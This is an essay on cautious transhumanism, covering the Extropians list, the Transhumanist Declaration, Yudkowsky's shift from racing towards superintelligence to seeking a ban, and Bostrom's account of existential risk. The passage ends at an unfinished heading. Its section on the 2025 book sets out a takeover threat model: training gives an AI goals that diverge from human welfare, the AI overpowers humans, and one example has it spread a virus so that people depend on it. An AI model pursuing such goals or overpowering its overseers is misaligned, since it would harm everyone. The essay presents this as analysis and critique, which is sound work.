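# Cautious transhumanism: favouring human enhancement while guarding against catastrophe

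## Transhumanism, existential risk and how the two came together

Transhumanism is the view that it is good to use technology to extend human life and abilities beyond their present limits. Its supporters hope for drugs that slow ageing and genetic changes that sharpen memory, and some of them expect human minds to run on computers one day. Since the late 1990s, some of the same people have argued that technology could also end human history, and they have come to put advanced artificial intelligence (AI) at or near the top of their list of dangers. The best known are Nick Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher who spent much of his career at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American theorist of AI. They support human enhancement but hold that preventing catastrophe comes first, even if that means delaying some technologies. "Cautious transhumanism" is a convenient label for this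 position, though no organisation goes by that name.

### The vocabulary

The biologist Julian Huxley used the word "transhumanism" in 1957, but its modern sense developed much later among enthusiasts writing to one another online. Bostrom (1998), in a message headed *Transhumanist Declaration*, gave the definition he had been using in conversation, that "we can and should use technology to overcome our biological limitations". He had just read a rival definition by Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student in Sweden, and decided to replace his own with one that combined a forecast, that technology will dramatically transform the human condition, and a judgement, that it is good to use rational methods to overcome biological limits. Somebody who would welcome a pill that kept people healthy to 150 is a transhumanist under either of Bostrom's definitions, but the newer one makes it easier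 to see that the forecast could come true and the result still be bad.

Enhancement means using technology to improve a human capacity beyond its normal range, as opposed to curing a disease. A drug that restores the memory of a patient with dementia is a treatment, but the same drug would be an enhancement if it gave a healthy student a better memory than anyone has ever had. The line between the two is blurred. Bostrom (2003), in *Transhumanist Values*, counts vaccination as an enhancement of the immune system, though few people think of a flu shot as taking them beyond the normal human range.

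The same essay defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An engineered virus capable of killing everyone is an example. So is a world dictatorship that no later generation could overthrow, even if it killed nobody. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would not qualify if civilisation later recovered.

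A superintelligence is an artificial mind that far surpasses the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't qualify, because it can only play chess. A superintelligence would also outdo the best physicists at physics, the best generals at strategy and the best novelists at fiction.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or humanity want. For example, an office assistant program asked for an empty inbox might delete every message, which follows the instruction but isn't what the owner wanted. The owner would lose some mail and then write a better instruction. Cautious transhumanists fear a similar mismatch in a superintelligence, because it might leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

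### From the Extropians list to AI safety

Transhumanism and concern about existential risk came together on the Extropians mailing list. Max More, a British philosopher who had moved to California, and a collaborator who went by Tom Morrow launched the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute a few years later. "Extropy" was a metaphorical opposite of entropy, and the group's early principles included "dynamic optimism" and "spontaneous order", a libertarian phrase for order that arises without central control. In a message to the list, More (2001) confirmed that the programmer Perry Metzger had started it and pointed to 1991 as the year. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* describes an archive of about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, on subjects from cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) to nanotechnology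 and AI. Contributors to the list included Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and Hal Finney, an early figure in Bitcoin.

Bostrom wanted an organisation with more academic standing. In February 1998 he and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. In its mission statement, which Bostrom (1998) circulated to the Extropians in *Announcement*, the association set the goal of turning transhumanism into "a mainstream academic discipline" and promised to make the public aware of "the benefits, but also the risks" of the relevant technologies. Bostrom later set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Sandberg also worked and where the study of existential risk became a research field.

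Yudkowsky moved away from the Extropians in a different direction. Some members of the Extropians list thought its talk was brilliant but had no consequences, and Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, recorded the complaint that it held too little discussion of "practical matters, what to do now". He started a list for people who wanted to bring superintelligence about, and then another, SL4, for discussing technologies at "Shock Level Four", the top of his scale of how startling a future technology is. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the first SL4 email was sent on 6 February 2000, and the Singularity Institute was founded on 27 July that year. The institute was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and became one of the first organisations devoted to AI safety.

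A participant's memoir, *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, describes the main dispute on SL4, which was whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with human-level ability in all areas, would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky, who had at first been eager to build superintelligence as fast as possible, argued that AGI would be dangerous by default. The memoir's author came to agree, but says some members never did. The memoir was written two decades after the events, and its author is unsure who belonged to which list, so it is better evidence of what people argued about than of who took part.

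The people who were not persuaded also built institutions. Metzger now chairs Alliance for the Future, a Washington nonprofit whose *About Us* gives its purpose as opposing "the escalating panic around AI". Its board also includes Guillaume Verdon, a founder of effective accelerationism, the online movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible. More later formulated the proactionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on those who would restrict a technology. In January 2026 More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and the artist and designer Natasha Vita-More met online to debate AI. The organisers' notice, *AI and Human Change*, presented them as longtime friends with different views, with Yudkowsky wanting a global halt and More wanting progress with informed risk-taking. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose writer openly sides with the pro-AI camp, reports More's reply that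 everyone alive is already dying of old age and that AGI could help. Vita-More told the others that they had known each other for decades and were "not aligned".

### What the movement signed up to

*The Transhumanist Declaration* is the closest thing the movement has to a creed. Baily, Sandberg and colleagues (1998) wrote it, and others later revised it. The 22 original authors included Bostrom and More. The board of Humanity+, formerly the World Transhumanist Association, adopted the current text in March 2009.

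The third clause of the Transhumanist Declaration warns that humanity faces serious risks, "especially from the misuse of new technologies", and that some realistic scenarios end in the loss of most or all of what people value. It adds that "although all progress is change, not all change is progress." Clause 4 calls for research into these prospects and careful thought about how to "reduce risks and expedite beneficial applications". This is close to what Bostrom calls differential technological development, the policy of slowing dangerous technologies while speeding protective ones. Clause 5 lists reducing existential risks among the "urgent priorities" that deserve heavy funding. The freedom most outsiders associate with transhumanism, wide personal choice over one's own body and mind, appears only in clause 8, the last. Its examples include memory aids, life extension, reproductive technologies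 and cryonics.

The 1998 wording had a different balance. Bostrom posted a draft, *Transhumanist Principles 2.1* (Bostrom, 1998), to the Extropians list on 27 March, twelve days before he announced the first Declaration. The appendix to *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) contains a later seven-clause version, dated 2002, which agrees with the draft almost word for word on the points that matter here.

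| Subject | Draft of March 1998 | Text of March 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast | Technology "will" radically change humanity | Humanity "stands to be profoundly affected" |
| Prohibition | Openness to new technology works better than bans | No such clause |
| Catastrophe | Extinction would be tragic, and so would losing the benefits to "technophobia and unnecessary prohibitions" | Serious risks have their own clause, and reducing existential risks is an urgent priority |
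| Enhancement | A "moral right" of those who want it | "Wide personal choice", with a list of examples |
| Future generations | No mention | "Moral responsibilities" towards them |

The 1998 text mentioned extinction in only half of one clause, and the other half warned against too much fear of technology. By 2009 that warning had gone, along with the general argument against bans. This was partly because the vocabulary now existed, since Bostrom had introduced the term "existential risk" in a 2002 paper. But the early text also reflected its writers' politics. Morrow objected that transhumanists could not easily call themselves politically neutral while condemning bans on research. Replying on the list, Bostrom (1998) kept the claim of neutrality but explained that it meant supporting no particular party, politician or platform. In the same reply, he also proposed adding that most transhumanists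 believe in "individual freedom and the free market". The 2002 version left that remark out, and the 2009 text instead calls for policy that respects individual rights and shows solidarity with people everywhere.

The 2009 Declaration did not commit transhumanists to putting caution first. Clause 5 lists existential risk first, but it treats preserving life and relieving grave suffering as equally urgent and doesn't specify which should take priority when they conflict. Max More could accept every clause and still want AGI soon. The Declaration also emphasises misuse, whereas Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to be lethal even in the hands of people who mean well. Bostrom's own 2003 essay goes further than the collective document, calling global security "the most fundamental and nonnegotiable requirement of the transhumanist project".

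### Two premises

The cautious position has two premises. The first is that enhancement is good, because longer, healthier and more capable lives are worth having and people should be free to seek them. The second is that some technologies could destroy everything that makes enhancement good, since no one would benefit from it if humanity went extinct.

Favouring human enhancement is compatible with guarding against catastrophe, though many people see a contradiction, because it doesn't require believing that all technology is good or that every technology is better sooner. "Transhumanism does not entail technological optimism," Bostrom wrote in 2003. Defenders of the position like to compare it to bridge-building. An engineer who refuses to open a bridge before it has passed its load tests wants people to cross it as much as those who are impatient to open it.

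The comparison shows that the premises are consistent, but it gives less support to the cautious view of AI. Bridge engineers have a mature theory of why bridges fall, and after a collapse, survivors can investigate and build a better bridge. An existential catastrophe would leave no survivors, or leave them unable to recover, which strengthens the case for testing beforehand. But bridge inspectors work with agreed standards that a sound bridge can meet. The claim that nobody yet knows how to build AI safely, and that every country must stop trying, goes much further and needs its own evidence.

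The second premise is also selective. In 2002 the bioethicists George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi proposed treating inheritable genetic modification of humans as a crime against humanity, arguing that enhanced and unenhanced people might end up slaughtering each other. In his history of transhumanism, Bostrom rejects that prediction for therapies that improve health, memory or lifespan. But he says it would be criminal to create an entity that could destroy the human race, "such as a superintelligent machine", without thorough risk analysis and adequate safeguards. A cautious transhumanist can therefore favour light regulation of genetic enhancement and strict regulation of AI on the same principles.

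The first premise still contains a tension. If the enhanced future is very valuable, losing it for ever would be very bad, which is a reason for care. But *Transhumanist Values* also observes that 150,000 people die every day without having had access to these technologies, and concludes that, other things being equal, this is a reason to move "as quickly as possible". Most of the disagreement among transhumanists is now about how far other things are equal.

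### The camps

Transhumanists and people with similar views fall into roughly five camps on AI. The first thinks the existential risk is small or nonexistent and expects great benefits. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has led Humanity+, holds this view, and More's position is close to it. The second accepts that the danger is grave but thinks the potential benefits justify it, often arguing that somebody will build superintelligence anyway and it would be better if that person were careful. Heads of AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, have reasoned this way. The third would not mind if machines replaced humanity, provided the machines were more intelligent. Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, is said to have called Elon Musk a "speciesist" for preferring humans. The fourth consists of effective accelerationists, whose most influential ally is the investor Marc Andreessen.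 The fifth, which includes Bostrom and Yudkowsky, wants to slow or stop the development of advanced AI, though Bostrom is mainly concerned with the order in which technologies arrive, while Yudkowsky mainly wants a halt.

Goertzel and Yudkowsky disagree mostly about a factual question, how likely a superintelligence is to turn out badly. The camp that welcomes replacement differs from the others over values, which no forecast would settle. In *Transhumanism*, the anthropologist Abou Farman (2022) puts machine intelligence that makes "fleshy humans obsolete" near the centre of the whole movement. This fits the third camp well but is a poor description of Bostrom's position. *Transhumanist Values* considers a painless replacement of the living population by six billion similar people and says that everyone should resist it, because human beings "are not disposable".

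Two other groups reject transhumanism altogether. Bioconservatives oppose human enhancement on moral, religious or social grounds. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres regard cautious transhumanism and accelerationism as branches of a single ideology, which they reject as a whole.

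## Yudkowsky's case: enhancement without limit, but no superintelligence yet

Eliezer Yudkowsky holds both premises of cautious transhumanism in an extreme form. He thinks it would be good for people to live a million years if physics allows it, and he thinks AI companies will kill everyone on Earth if they build a superintelligence with anything like today's methods. Until he was 23, he wanted superintelligence as soon as anybody could build it, and later wrote a series of essays about how he had gone wrong.

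### Life and intelligence with no upper bound

In a short 2007 essay, Yudkowsky presented transhumanism as a simpler version of ordinary humanism. He begins with a six-year-old girl lying unconscious on a railway line. Nearly everyone agrees that it would be good to pull her off the tracks, and to cure a 45-year-old of a debilitating illness. Both judgements seem to follow from the rule that life and health are good while death and sickness are bad. Yudkowsky then applies this rule to a 95-year-old dying of old age and a 120-year-old starting to feel slightly unwell. No doctor can restore either of them to full vigour today, but he says it would of course be good to do so if somebody could.

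Anyone who disagrees has to believe that saving a life is good up to some age and bad after it, and Yudkowsky asks which age that is and why. He also thinks the newness of a remedy makes no moral difference, since a stretcher, penicillin and a future treatment by microscopic machines are all ways of keeping somebody alive.

Yudkowsky applies the same argument to intelligence. He imagines a nine-year-old boy whose IQ of 120 will slowly fall to 110, because of lead in his surroundings or a brain disease, unless somebody intervenes. Protecting him is clearly good. His sister has an IQ of 110, and a new technology could gradually raise it to 120 "without negative side effects". Yudkowsky reasons that if 120 is better than 110 for the boy, it is better for the girl too. People who would protect the boy's IQ but not raise his sister's must explain why ten points are worth keeping but not worth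 gaining. If they can't, they lose the moral distinction between treatment and enhancement, on which many bioconservatives rest their case.

Yudkowsky sees no point at which human enhancement should stop. He argues that if 150 years of healthy life are good, so are 500, and that IQ could rise past 180 and beyond the human range. An upper limit would be a special case, and he counts special cases against a moral theory because they make it longer to state. Whether a body can last a million years is a question for science, but he thinks a healthy life would be desirable at any length.

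Yudkowsky's comparisons between neighbouring cases are persuasive, but they don't establish that there is no upper bound. Many good things have a best amount. A patient with a body temperature of 35 degrees would be better off at 37, but it doesn't follow that 41 would be better still. Yudkowsky could reply that temperature matters only as a means to health, whereas life is good in itself, but intelligence is at least partly a means too. Nobody can name the age at which more life stops being good, but that doesn't settle much, since some men are bald even though nobody can name the number of hairs that separates them from the rest.

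Yudkowsky was more tentative about very long lives when the science journalist John Horgan asked him about immortality in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. He replied that he wants to live one more day, expects to want the same tomorrow, and so, by something like mathematical induction, wants to live for ever. But he admitted that he couldn't really imagine himself a trillion years from now.

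### Where risk enters

Yudkowsky's essay mentions only once that the sister's treatment has no negative side effects. This condition doesn't change the ranking of outcomes, because whether an IQ of 120 is better than 110 doesn't depend on how somebody gets there, but it greatly affects what anyone should do. If the treatment killed one child in a hundred, sensible parents would refuse it for the girl, and they would refuse it for the boy too if ten IQ points were all he stood to lose. The dying 95-year-old would be wise to accept the same odds. The right choice depends on the size of the risk compared with what is at stake. Even without the condition, then, Yudkowsky is still right that it doesn't matter whether a doctor calls the procedure a treatment or an enhancement.

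His indifference to how new a technology is is less convincing. The date of invention has no moral weight, but it is evidence about side effects. Doctors know what penicillin does because they have given it to enormous numbers of people, and no treatment has that record on its first day. Yudkowsky had himself suggested that enhancements of the mind tend to have drawbacks. *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), a message to the Extropians list, announced a web page about what he called Algernon's Law, that any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage. The idea is that if a small biological change made people cleverer without any drawback, natural selection would probably have spread it long ago. The drawback might be trivial to a modern person, such as a bigger appetite, or it might be serious.

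Side effects can also fall on other people. A bad drug harms those who take it, and doctors withdraw it, but no gain in intelligence could make up for a technology that might kill everyone. The 2007 essay discusses only which outcomes are good. It doesn't address which technologies are too dangerous to use, a question Yudkowsky had gotten wrong for much of the previous decade.

### The race to superintelligence, 1996 to 2001

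In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls reading *A Step Farther Out* at the age of nine, a book in which the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle answered predictions that the world would soon run out of food and resources. Yudkowsky came to see history as a long fight between the scientists and engineers who had raised living standards and the people who had opposed smallpox vaccination, steam engines and anaesthetics in childbirth. He especially disliked people who tried to take a position between the two sides, who remarked that technology has risks as well as benefits and set up committees to display their caution.

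He was also a transhumanist from early on. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, another essay of 2008, he calls intelligence the most unfairly distributed human advantage and recalls his plan to fix this by making everyone smarter, himself included. At eleven he expected to do it with nanotechnology, the building of materials and machines atom by atom. In 1996 he came across the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI good at designing AI improves itself, and the improved version improves itself further. He decided at once to spend his life creating one. That year he wrote to the Extropians that the interim meaning of life was to reach the Singularity "as fast as possible!" By "Singularity" he then meant the creation of minds smarter than human ones.

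People asked him how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral. He answered that it takes intelligence to understand morality, so a vastly greater intelligence would be vastly more moral. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he reconstructs a more elaborate argument from 1997. Let p be the probability that life has a meaning, and let V(a) be the value of an action a if it does. If life has no meaning, every action is worth zero. The expected value of the action is then

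EV(a) = p × V(a) + (1 − p) × 0 = p × V(a).

Since p multiplies the value of every action equally, it can't change which action is best, so a person may as well assume that life has a meaning. Humans have failed to discover that meaning, so they should build a superintelligence to find it. Anyone who objects that the machine would wipe out humanity must believe either that wiping out humanity is right or that nothing is right, and if nothing is right, there is no reason not to build it.

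The arithmetic is correct, but the last step leaves out the possibility that killing everyone is wrong and the machine does it anyway. Yudkowsky missed this because he assumed that any mind that worked out what was right would feel compelled to do it. But a fraudster can understand that fraud is wrong and still commit it. In another of the 2008 essays, Yudkowsky partly blames his refusal to define "intelligence". He had seen other people define it badly, so he left it vague and read widely in neuroscience and evolutionary psychology instead. The reading was useful, but because he had left the term vague, he included morality in his idea of intelligence without noticing.

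Bostrom had pointed out the gap in December 1998, when he told Yudkowsky on the Extropians list that some very intelligent people are very wicked, and that recognising what is good is different from being motivated to do it. He proposed building strong moral drives into superintelligences, including a high value on human survival, and taking as many precautions as there was time for. In his reply, Yudkowsky (1998) called the proposal "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that programmers would make mistakes in writing down the values, and that an AI with too rigid a definition of "human" might keep people alive for ever, forbidden to change and screaming with boredom. He thought it would be better to have the AI look for the correct moral answers itself, and even that it would be immoral to make sure it was kind to humans. He was also sure that delay always did some harm, though circumstances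 could affect how much.

This exchange doesn't quite fit the account Yudkowsky gave later. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* he says he used to regard any movement towards superintelligence as "a pure good without a hint of danger". But in 1998 he could describe an AI hell in some detail, and thought people would create it by trying to control the AI. He had already noticed that nobody knows how to write human values down correctly, which is a large part of what is now called the alignment problem, and had concluded that nobody should try. Yudkowsky warns that he doesn't trust his memory of his old arguments and finds his early writing too painful to reread, so the 1998 message is better evidence of what he thought then.

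Yudkowsky's first real doubt about technology came from nanotechnology, not AI. In 1997 or 1998 he followed a debate about whether people could defend themselves against weapons made with it. Some of his fellow enthusiasts thought it would be easy. He found this foolish, since nobody could even secure a computer network, where engineers can inspect every one and zero. When someone suggested walls made of a diamond-like material, he answered that diamond doesn't stop a nuclear weapon. By the end of the debate, as he tells it in *Raised in Technophilia*, he had first realised that all the intelligent life that began on Earth could die out. Until then he had known that individual people could die, but had treated the future itself as indestructible.

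Yudkowsky kept his existing plan to build superintelligence, but for a new reason. He decided that humanity had to build it before nanotechnology arrived. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) put the chance of nanotechnology by 2010 at about even and thought it might well come sooner. At the existing rate of progress, he expected AI only around 2020 and the copying of human minds onto computers around 2040. He thought AI was the easiest of these to speed up with money and volunteers, so he set 2010 as the deadline for a self-improving AI and said 2005 would be better. He wrote that humanity could not afford to be "picky, at all" about what kind of Singularity it got. He told supporters to resist attempts to regulate AI, to evade the rules if governments passed them anyway, and to be ready to move the project to Australia or China.

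The nanotechnological weapons did not appear by 2010 and still haven't. By Yudkowsky's later reckoning, anyone who had carried out the plan on schedule would have killed everyone to escape a danger that never came. This is a good reason to distrust any argument for racing towards one dangerous technology because another is about to arrive. It is also a reason to be wary of Yudkowsky's own forecasts. In 2008 a reader called Cormac asked him how far his past failures had lowered his confidence in his current thinking, and the question is still fair. Part of the answer is that his present argument doesn't depend on a date, since a badly designed superintelligence would be as deadly in 2060 as in 2030, although his demand that everyone stop now does depend on dates to some extent.

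### Friendly AI and the decision to stop

After founding the Singularity Institute in 2000, Yudkowsky began to study how to give an AI a morality. He called the goal Friendly AI, meaning AI that is benevolent towards people. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he tried to describe the design such a machine would need and to analyse how its psychology would differ from a human one. Most researchers would now call this alignment work.

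Friendly AI began as Yudkowsky's backup plan. He still expected a superintelligence to discover the true morality for itself, but he wanted a plan in case there was none to discover, which he thought unlikely. Having a backup made it easier for him to change his mind, because he could admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, and later a 20% chance, without giving up on superintelligence. He later thought it had also made the change too slow, because he never had to confront the mistake as a whole. He went on planning to start programming as soon as the institute had the money.

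That ended in late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 designs and concluded that they would have killed everyone, including him, if anyone had built them (Yudkowsky, 2008, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*). An AI pursues whatever goals it has, and only a tiny proportion of possible goals are compatible with human survival, so builders who leave the goals to chance are very unlikely to get one that is. He wrote that he had finally understood that "Nature was allowed to kill me". He could mean well, follow the rules of science and run a better project than anyone else, and still die if the design was wrong. He concluded that, while he was ignorant, only refusing to proceed until he knew it was safe could have saved him.

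The most common objection to stopping is that somebody less careful will carry on. Yudkowsky once made this objection himself. He now replies that being the most careful project does not help if even that project fails. The strength of this reply depends on careful builders' chance of making a safe superintelligence, which Yudkowsky believes is very low. If they had one chance in two and careless builders had one in twenty, it would matter a great deal who finished first, and there would be a case for careful people to race. If careful builders had one chance in a thousand, winning the race would gain almost nothing and would use up time in which somebody might have found a better method.

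Some of his readers thought his alternative was unrealistic. One commenter on the essay, apparently Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, objected that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so people who insisted on solving it first would probably lose the race. He added that anyone who studied safety without a concrete design would miss important things. This second objection has held up fairly well, because much of what researchers now know about how AI systems deceive people comes from real systems. Yudkowsky can accept the objection about losing the race, and it is part of why he now wants everyone to stop, where he once only wanted his own project to be careful.

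### Why he rejects the middle ground

Yudkowsky started as a technophile, learned that technology can be dangerous, and now favours some technologies and opposes others. He insists that this is not a compromise between extremes, though it can look like one. In *Raised in Technophilia* he writes that looking for a middle way is usually a mistake. He also says that his old contempt for people in the middle delayed his change of mind, because any doubt about technology felt like joining them.

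Yudkowsky has kept most of his earlier views on regulation. He still thinks technophiles are right about the harm that fearful governments do, and he argues that slow approval of new drugs kills more people than it saves. In the interview with Horgan, he wanted employing somebody to be as easy as it was in 1900 and wanted obstacles to building houses removed. But he has become more sympathetic to technophobes' warnings about the harm that technology can do, and he no longer believes that science or private industry would handle AI any better than governments. His outlook, which he has called "technovolatile", favours very light controls on most things and a prohibition on superintelligence, whereas a compromise between the two camps might put moderate controls on everything.

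One of Yudkowsky's readers, Brian Jaress, was puzzled that anyone would need a crisis to reach this view. Jaress wrote that it was obvious both that technology had improved the average person's life overall and that this didn't make every particular technology good. Most people who have never joined a movement for or against technology would probably agree. Yudkowsky refuses to be called a moderate partly because of the two camps he grew up with. He differs from Jaress in being nearly certain about what superintelligence would do, and he has to give reasons for that certainty.

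### The argument of the 2025 book

He gave them at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky and Soares helped write, makes much the same case more briefly on MIRI's behalf.

The argument starts from the claim that AI won't stop improving when it reaches human level. Bensinger and colleagues give the example of Go programs, which within about a year went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one to the best. The same could happen with science, business and war. Yudkowsky told Horgan that the speed of the change would depend on how much each improvement an AI makes to itself helps it find the next. Suppose each improvement makes the AI clever enough to find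 another that is k times as large. If k is 1.5, the improvement ten rounds later is almost 58 times the size of the first. If k is 0.5, all the improvements never add up to more than twice the first one. He expects k to stay above 1 for a long stretch, partly because chess programs kept getting better with more effort after they had passed the best human players.

Yudkowsky next claims that a superintelligence would have goals and act on them. An AI that can run a company or find a cure for a disease has to plan, notice obstacles and get round them. Companies are spending billions to get AI workers that can do this without supervision.

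Yudkowsky also argues that training would probably give an AI the wrong goals. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that an AI that mostly does what its makers want during training may behave very differently once it is smarter, because small deviations in a weak system can become large ones in a powerful one. He and Yudkowsky compare this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and it gave them a liking for sex and sweet food. When people became clever enough, they invented contraception and artificial sweeteners, which satisfy those likings without serving their original purpose. An AI that learns to please its trainers might likewise come to want something that overlaps with human welfare only while the AI is weak.

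Wrong goals would be fatal even if the machine had no ill will. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport quotes Yudkowsky's comparison with builders who put up a skyscraper on an ant heap and kill the ants despite having nothing against them. A superintelligence might want the atmosphere's oxygen for some industrial purpose, run machinery that gave off too much heat for people to survive, or kill people to prevent them from building a rival.

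Humans would also be unable to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a war against a superintelligence to a battle between an army of the 1800s and a modern one. They also tell a story in which an AI releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, so that people have to turn to the AI for cures. They offer this as an example rather than a prediction, since something much smarter than its opponents would have many ways to win, including some nobody has thought of. Because they believe every existing plan for preventing this will fail, they call for a worldwide ban on building superintelligence. This is a change for Yudkowsky, who told Horgan in the earlier interview that he couldn't see how any law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for very long.

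*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, finds some parts of this case well supported and others not. The reviewer agrees that humans could not contain a superintelligence with its own long-term goals, and compares their plans for doing so to five-year-olds organising a raid on the biscuits. The reviewer is much less sure that companies can't build an AI that is extremely good at answering questions honestly and has no long-term goals beyond that. The review says the book assumes they can't without defending the assumption properly. It also says the book fails to show that waiting for clearer warning signs would be too dangerous. Waiting would be fatal only if a lab reached superintelligence very suddenly, and the review finds the book weakest on that point.

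The reviewer observes that some behaviour is already easy to train, such as answering four every time when asked for the sum of two and two. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that training an AI to want the right things is far harder, and a correct answer to a test question does reveal little about what a system would do with great power. But the evolution comparison doesn't prove that such training is impossible. Natural selection involved no foresight and no checks on what creatures wanted, whereas AI developers can inspect a system and train it again. The comparison supports the claim that good behaviour in training is weak evidence of good goals, but it gives less support to the claim that everyone will certainly die.

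Other reviewers have been harsher or have criticised different parts of the argument. Lawfare, which publishes on law and security, finds the central thesis unproven because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Chilson (2026) says that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, which the book doesn't supply. Direct evidence of what a superintelligence does would arrive too late to be useful, so some reliance on analogy is unavoidable. That is a reason to take the risk seriously without sharing the authors' confidence. The reviewer in The Argument takes roughly this position, unconvinced by parts of the book but certain that companies should not be trying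 to build a superintelligence.

### Superintelligence later

Yudkowsky's objection to superintelligence is conditional, although the book's title makes it sound permanent. Bensinger and colleagues expect extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's "current technical understanding or methods". Yudkowsky told Horgan that outcomes are not good by default but that people can make them good through hard work. He said a designer with enough knowledge could choose, from the enormous range of possible minds, one that doesn't want to hurt anybody. He has also written about what people should ask a Friendly AI to do, once they know how to build one.

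A permanent ban on superintelligence would be hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's 2007 essay, which argued that intelligence is good with no upper limit and that minds should keep growing past the human range. People who did so for long enough would become superintelligences themselves, or something close to it. Ruling out such minds forever would add the kind of special exception he told bioethicists to give up. He can, however, consistently oppose building one before anyone understands what goals it will have.

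Yudkowsky kept to his position in the January 2026 debate with More, Sandberg and Vita-More. Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), a short online summary of the event, describes his view as being that everyone dies if anyone builds a "black-box superintelligence", meaning one whose workings its makers can't see. Current AI models are largely black boxes, because their abilities sit in billions of numbers that training produces and nobody can fully interpret. The phrase may be the summary's and not his, but in 2008 he wrote that any black box could contain a trap and that the only way to know was to open it. He doubts that people with today's abilities will come to understand such systems in time, so he would like to make some people smarter first.

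## Bostrom's case: safety before speed, and protective technology first

Nick Bostrom was already recommending precautions in 1998, so he did not have to change his mind as Yudkowsky did. In two papers over the next five years, he explained why safety should come before speed. His argument covers any technology that could end human history, so it depends less than Yudkowsky's on a prediction about AI. It also led him to a milder policy, in which governments would influence which technologies arrive first, since he doubted they could permanently stop a profitable one.

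### Disasters nobody can learn from

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A car theft and a fatal car crash may each affect one person, but only the theft allows recovery. A recession and a genocide differ in the same way at the scale of a country. The thinning of the ozone layer affects everyone, but humanity can recover from it. An existential risk affects everyone and allows no recovery. By this standard, even the Black Death and the Second World War were small, because neither determined humanity's long-term fate.

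People have learned to handle most dangers by trial and error, such as by avoiding a berry after it poisons somebody. Bostrom argues that this can't work for existential risks, because there would be no chance to learn from an error. People would have to foresee the danger and pay for precautions before anything had gone wrong. He expects them to be bad at this, because their institutions and moral habits developed in response to disasters that left survivors. Markets will also provide too little protection against extinction, because the protection benefits everyone on Earth and whoever pays for it receives only a tiny share of the benefit.

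This rules out learning from a final catastrophe, but not from smaller errors. Bostrom mentions that minor meteor impacts help people estimate the danger from large ones, though he thinks most of the serious risks have no such precedent. People disagree about whether AI has one. Studying a chatbot that deceives its users may help engineers prevent a superintelligence from doing the same, but the lessons may apply only to chatbots.

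Bostrom also argues that a danger nobody can yet measure can still count as a risk. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but he still calls the test an existential risk, because people have to act on the probabilities they have at the time. He regards acting on such probabilities as the sound part of the precautionary principle, the rule that a possible serious harm justifies restriction before anyone has proved the harm. He thinks stronger versions, which fix in advance who bears the burden of proof, easily become too simple.

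Bostrom's subjective opinion was that an existential disaster had at least a 25% chance of happening, and perhaps a much higher one. Among the causes of sudden extinction, he ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, the possibility that humanity is living in a computer simulation that is shut down third, and badly programmed superintelligence fourth. He intended the ranking as a starting point for discussion. It now looks dated, since nobody has built the self-replicating machines at the top of it.

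### Why standing still would also be a disaster

Bostrom counts permanently giving up invention to avoid dangerous technology as itself an existential disaster, because his definition includes the loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. He thinks part of that potential is to become posthuman, by which he means living in a society of people with far greater abilities and much longer lives than anyone has now.

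He divides existential disasters into four kinds. A "bang" is sudden extinction. In a "crunch", people survive but never reach the posthuman stage. In a "shriek", they reach only a narrow and disappointing version of it, and in a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually loses whatever made it valuable. In one of his crunches, a religious or ecological movement takes over the world and uses advanced surveillance to prevent all further progress. In another, which he calls technological arrest, the transition to posthumanity proves too difficult. He concludes that without technology the chance of avoiding existential disaster would be nil.

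That conclusion follows partly from how he defines the terms. A bioconservative who thinks ordinary human life is good enough for as long as it lasts would see no disaster in a world that stayed as it is. But Bostrom has another argument available that doesn't depend on his definitions. A body at least a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once every half million years, and he thinks one of three to ten kilometres could cause human extinction. A society with rockets and nuclear bombs could probably divert it if it had enough warning, while a society without them would eventually be hit.

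Neither argument is a strong objection to a temporary pause. Bostrom put the chance of an impact by a kilometre-wide object at about one in 5,000 per century, and most such impacts would leave survivors. He also thought crunches much less likely than bangs, and advised against letting them dominate our thinking unless progress slowed substantially.

### Maxipok

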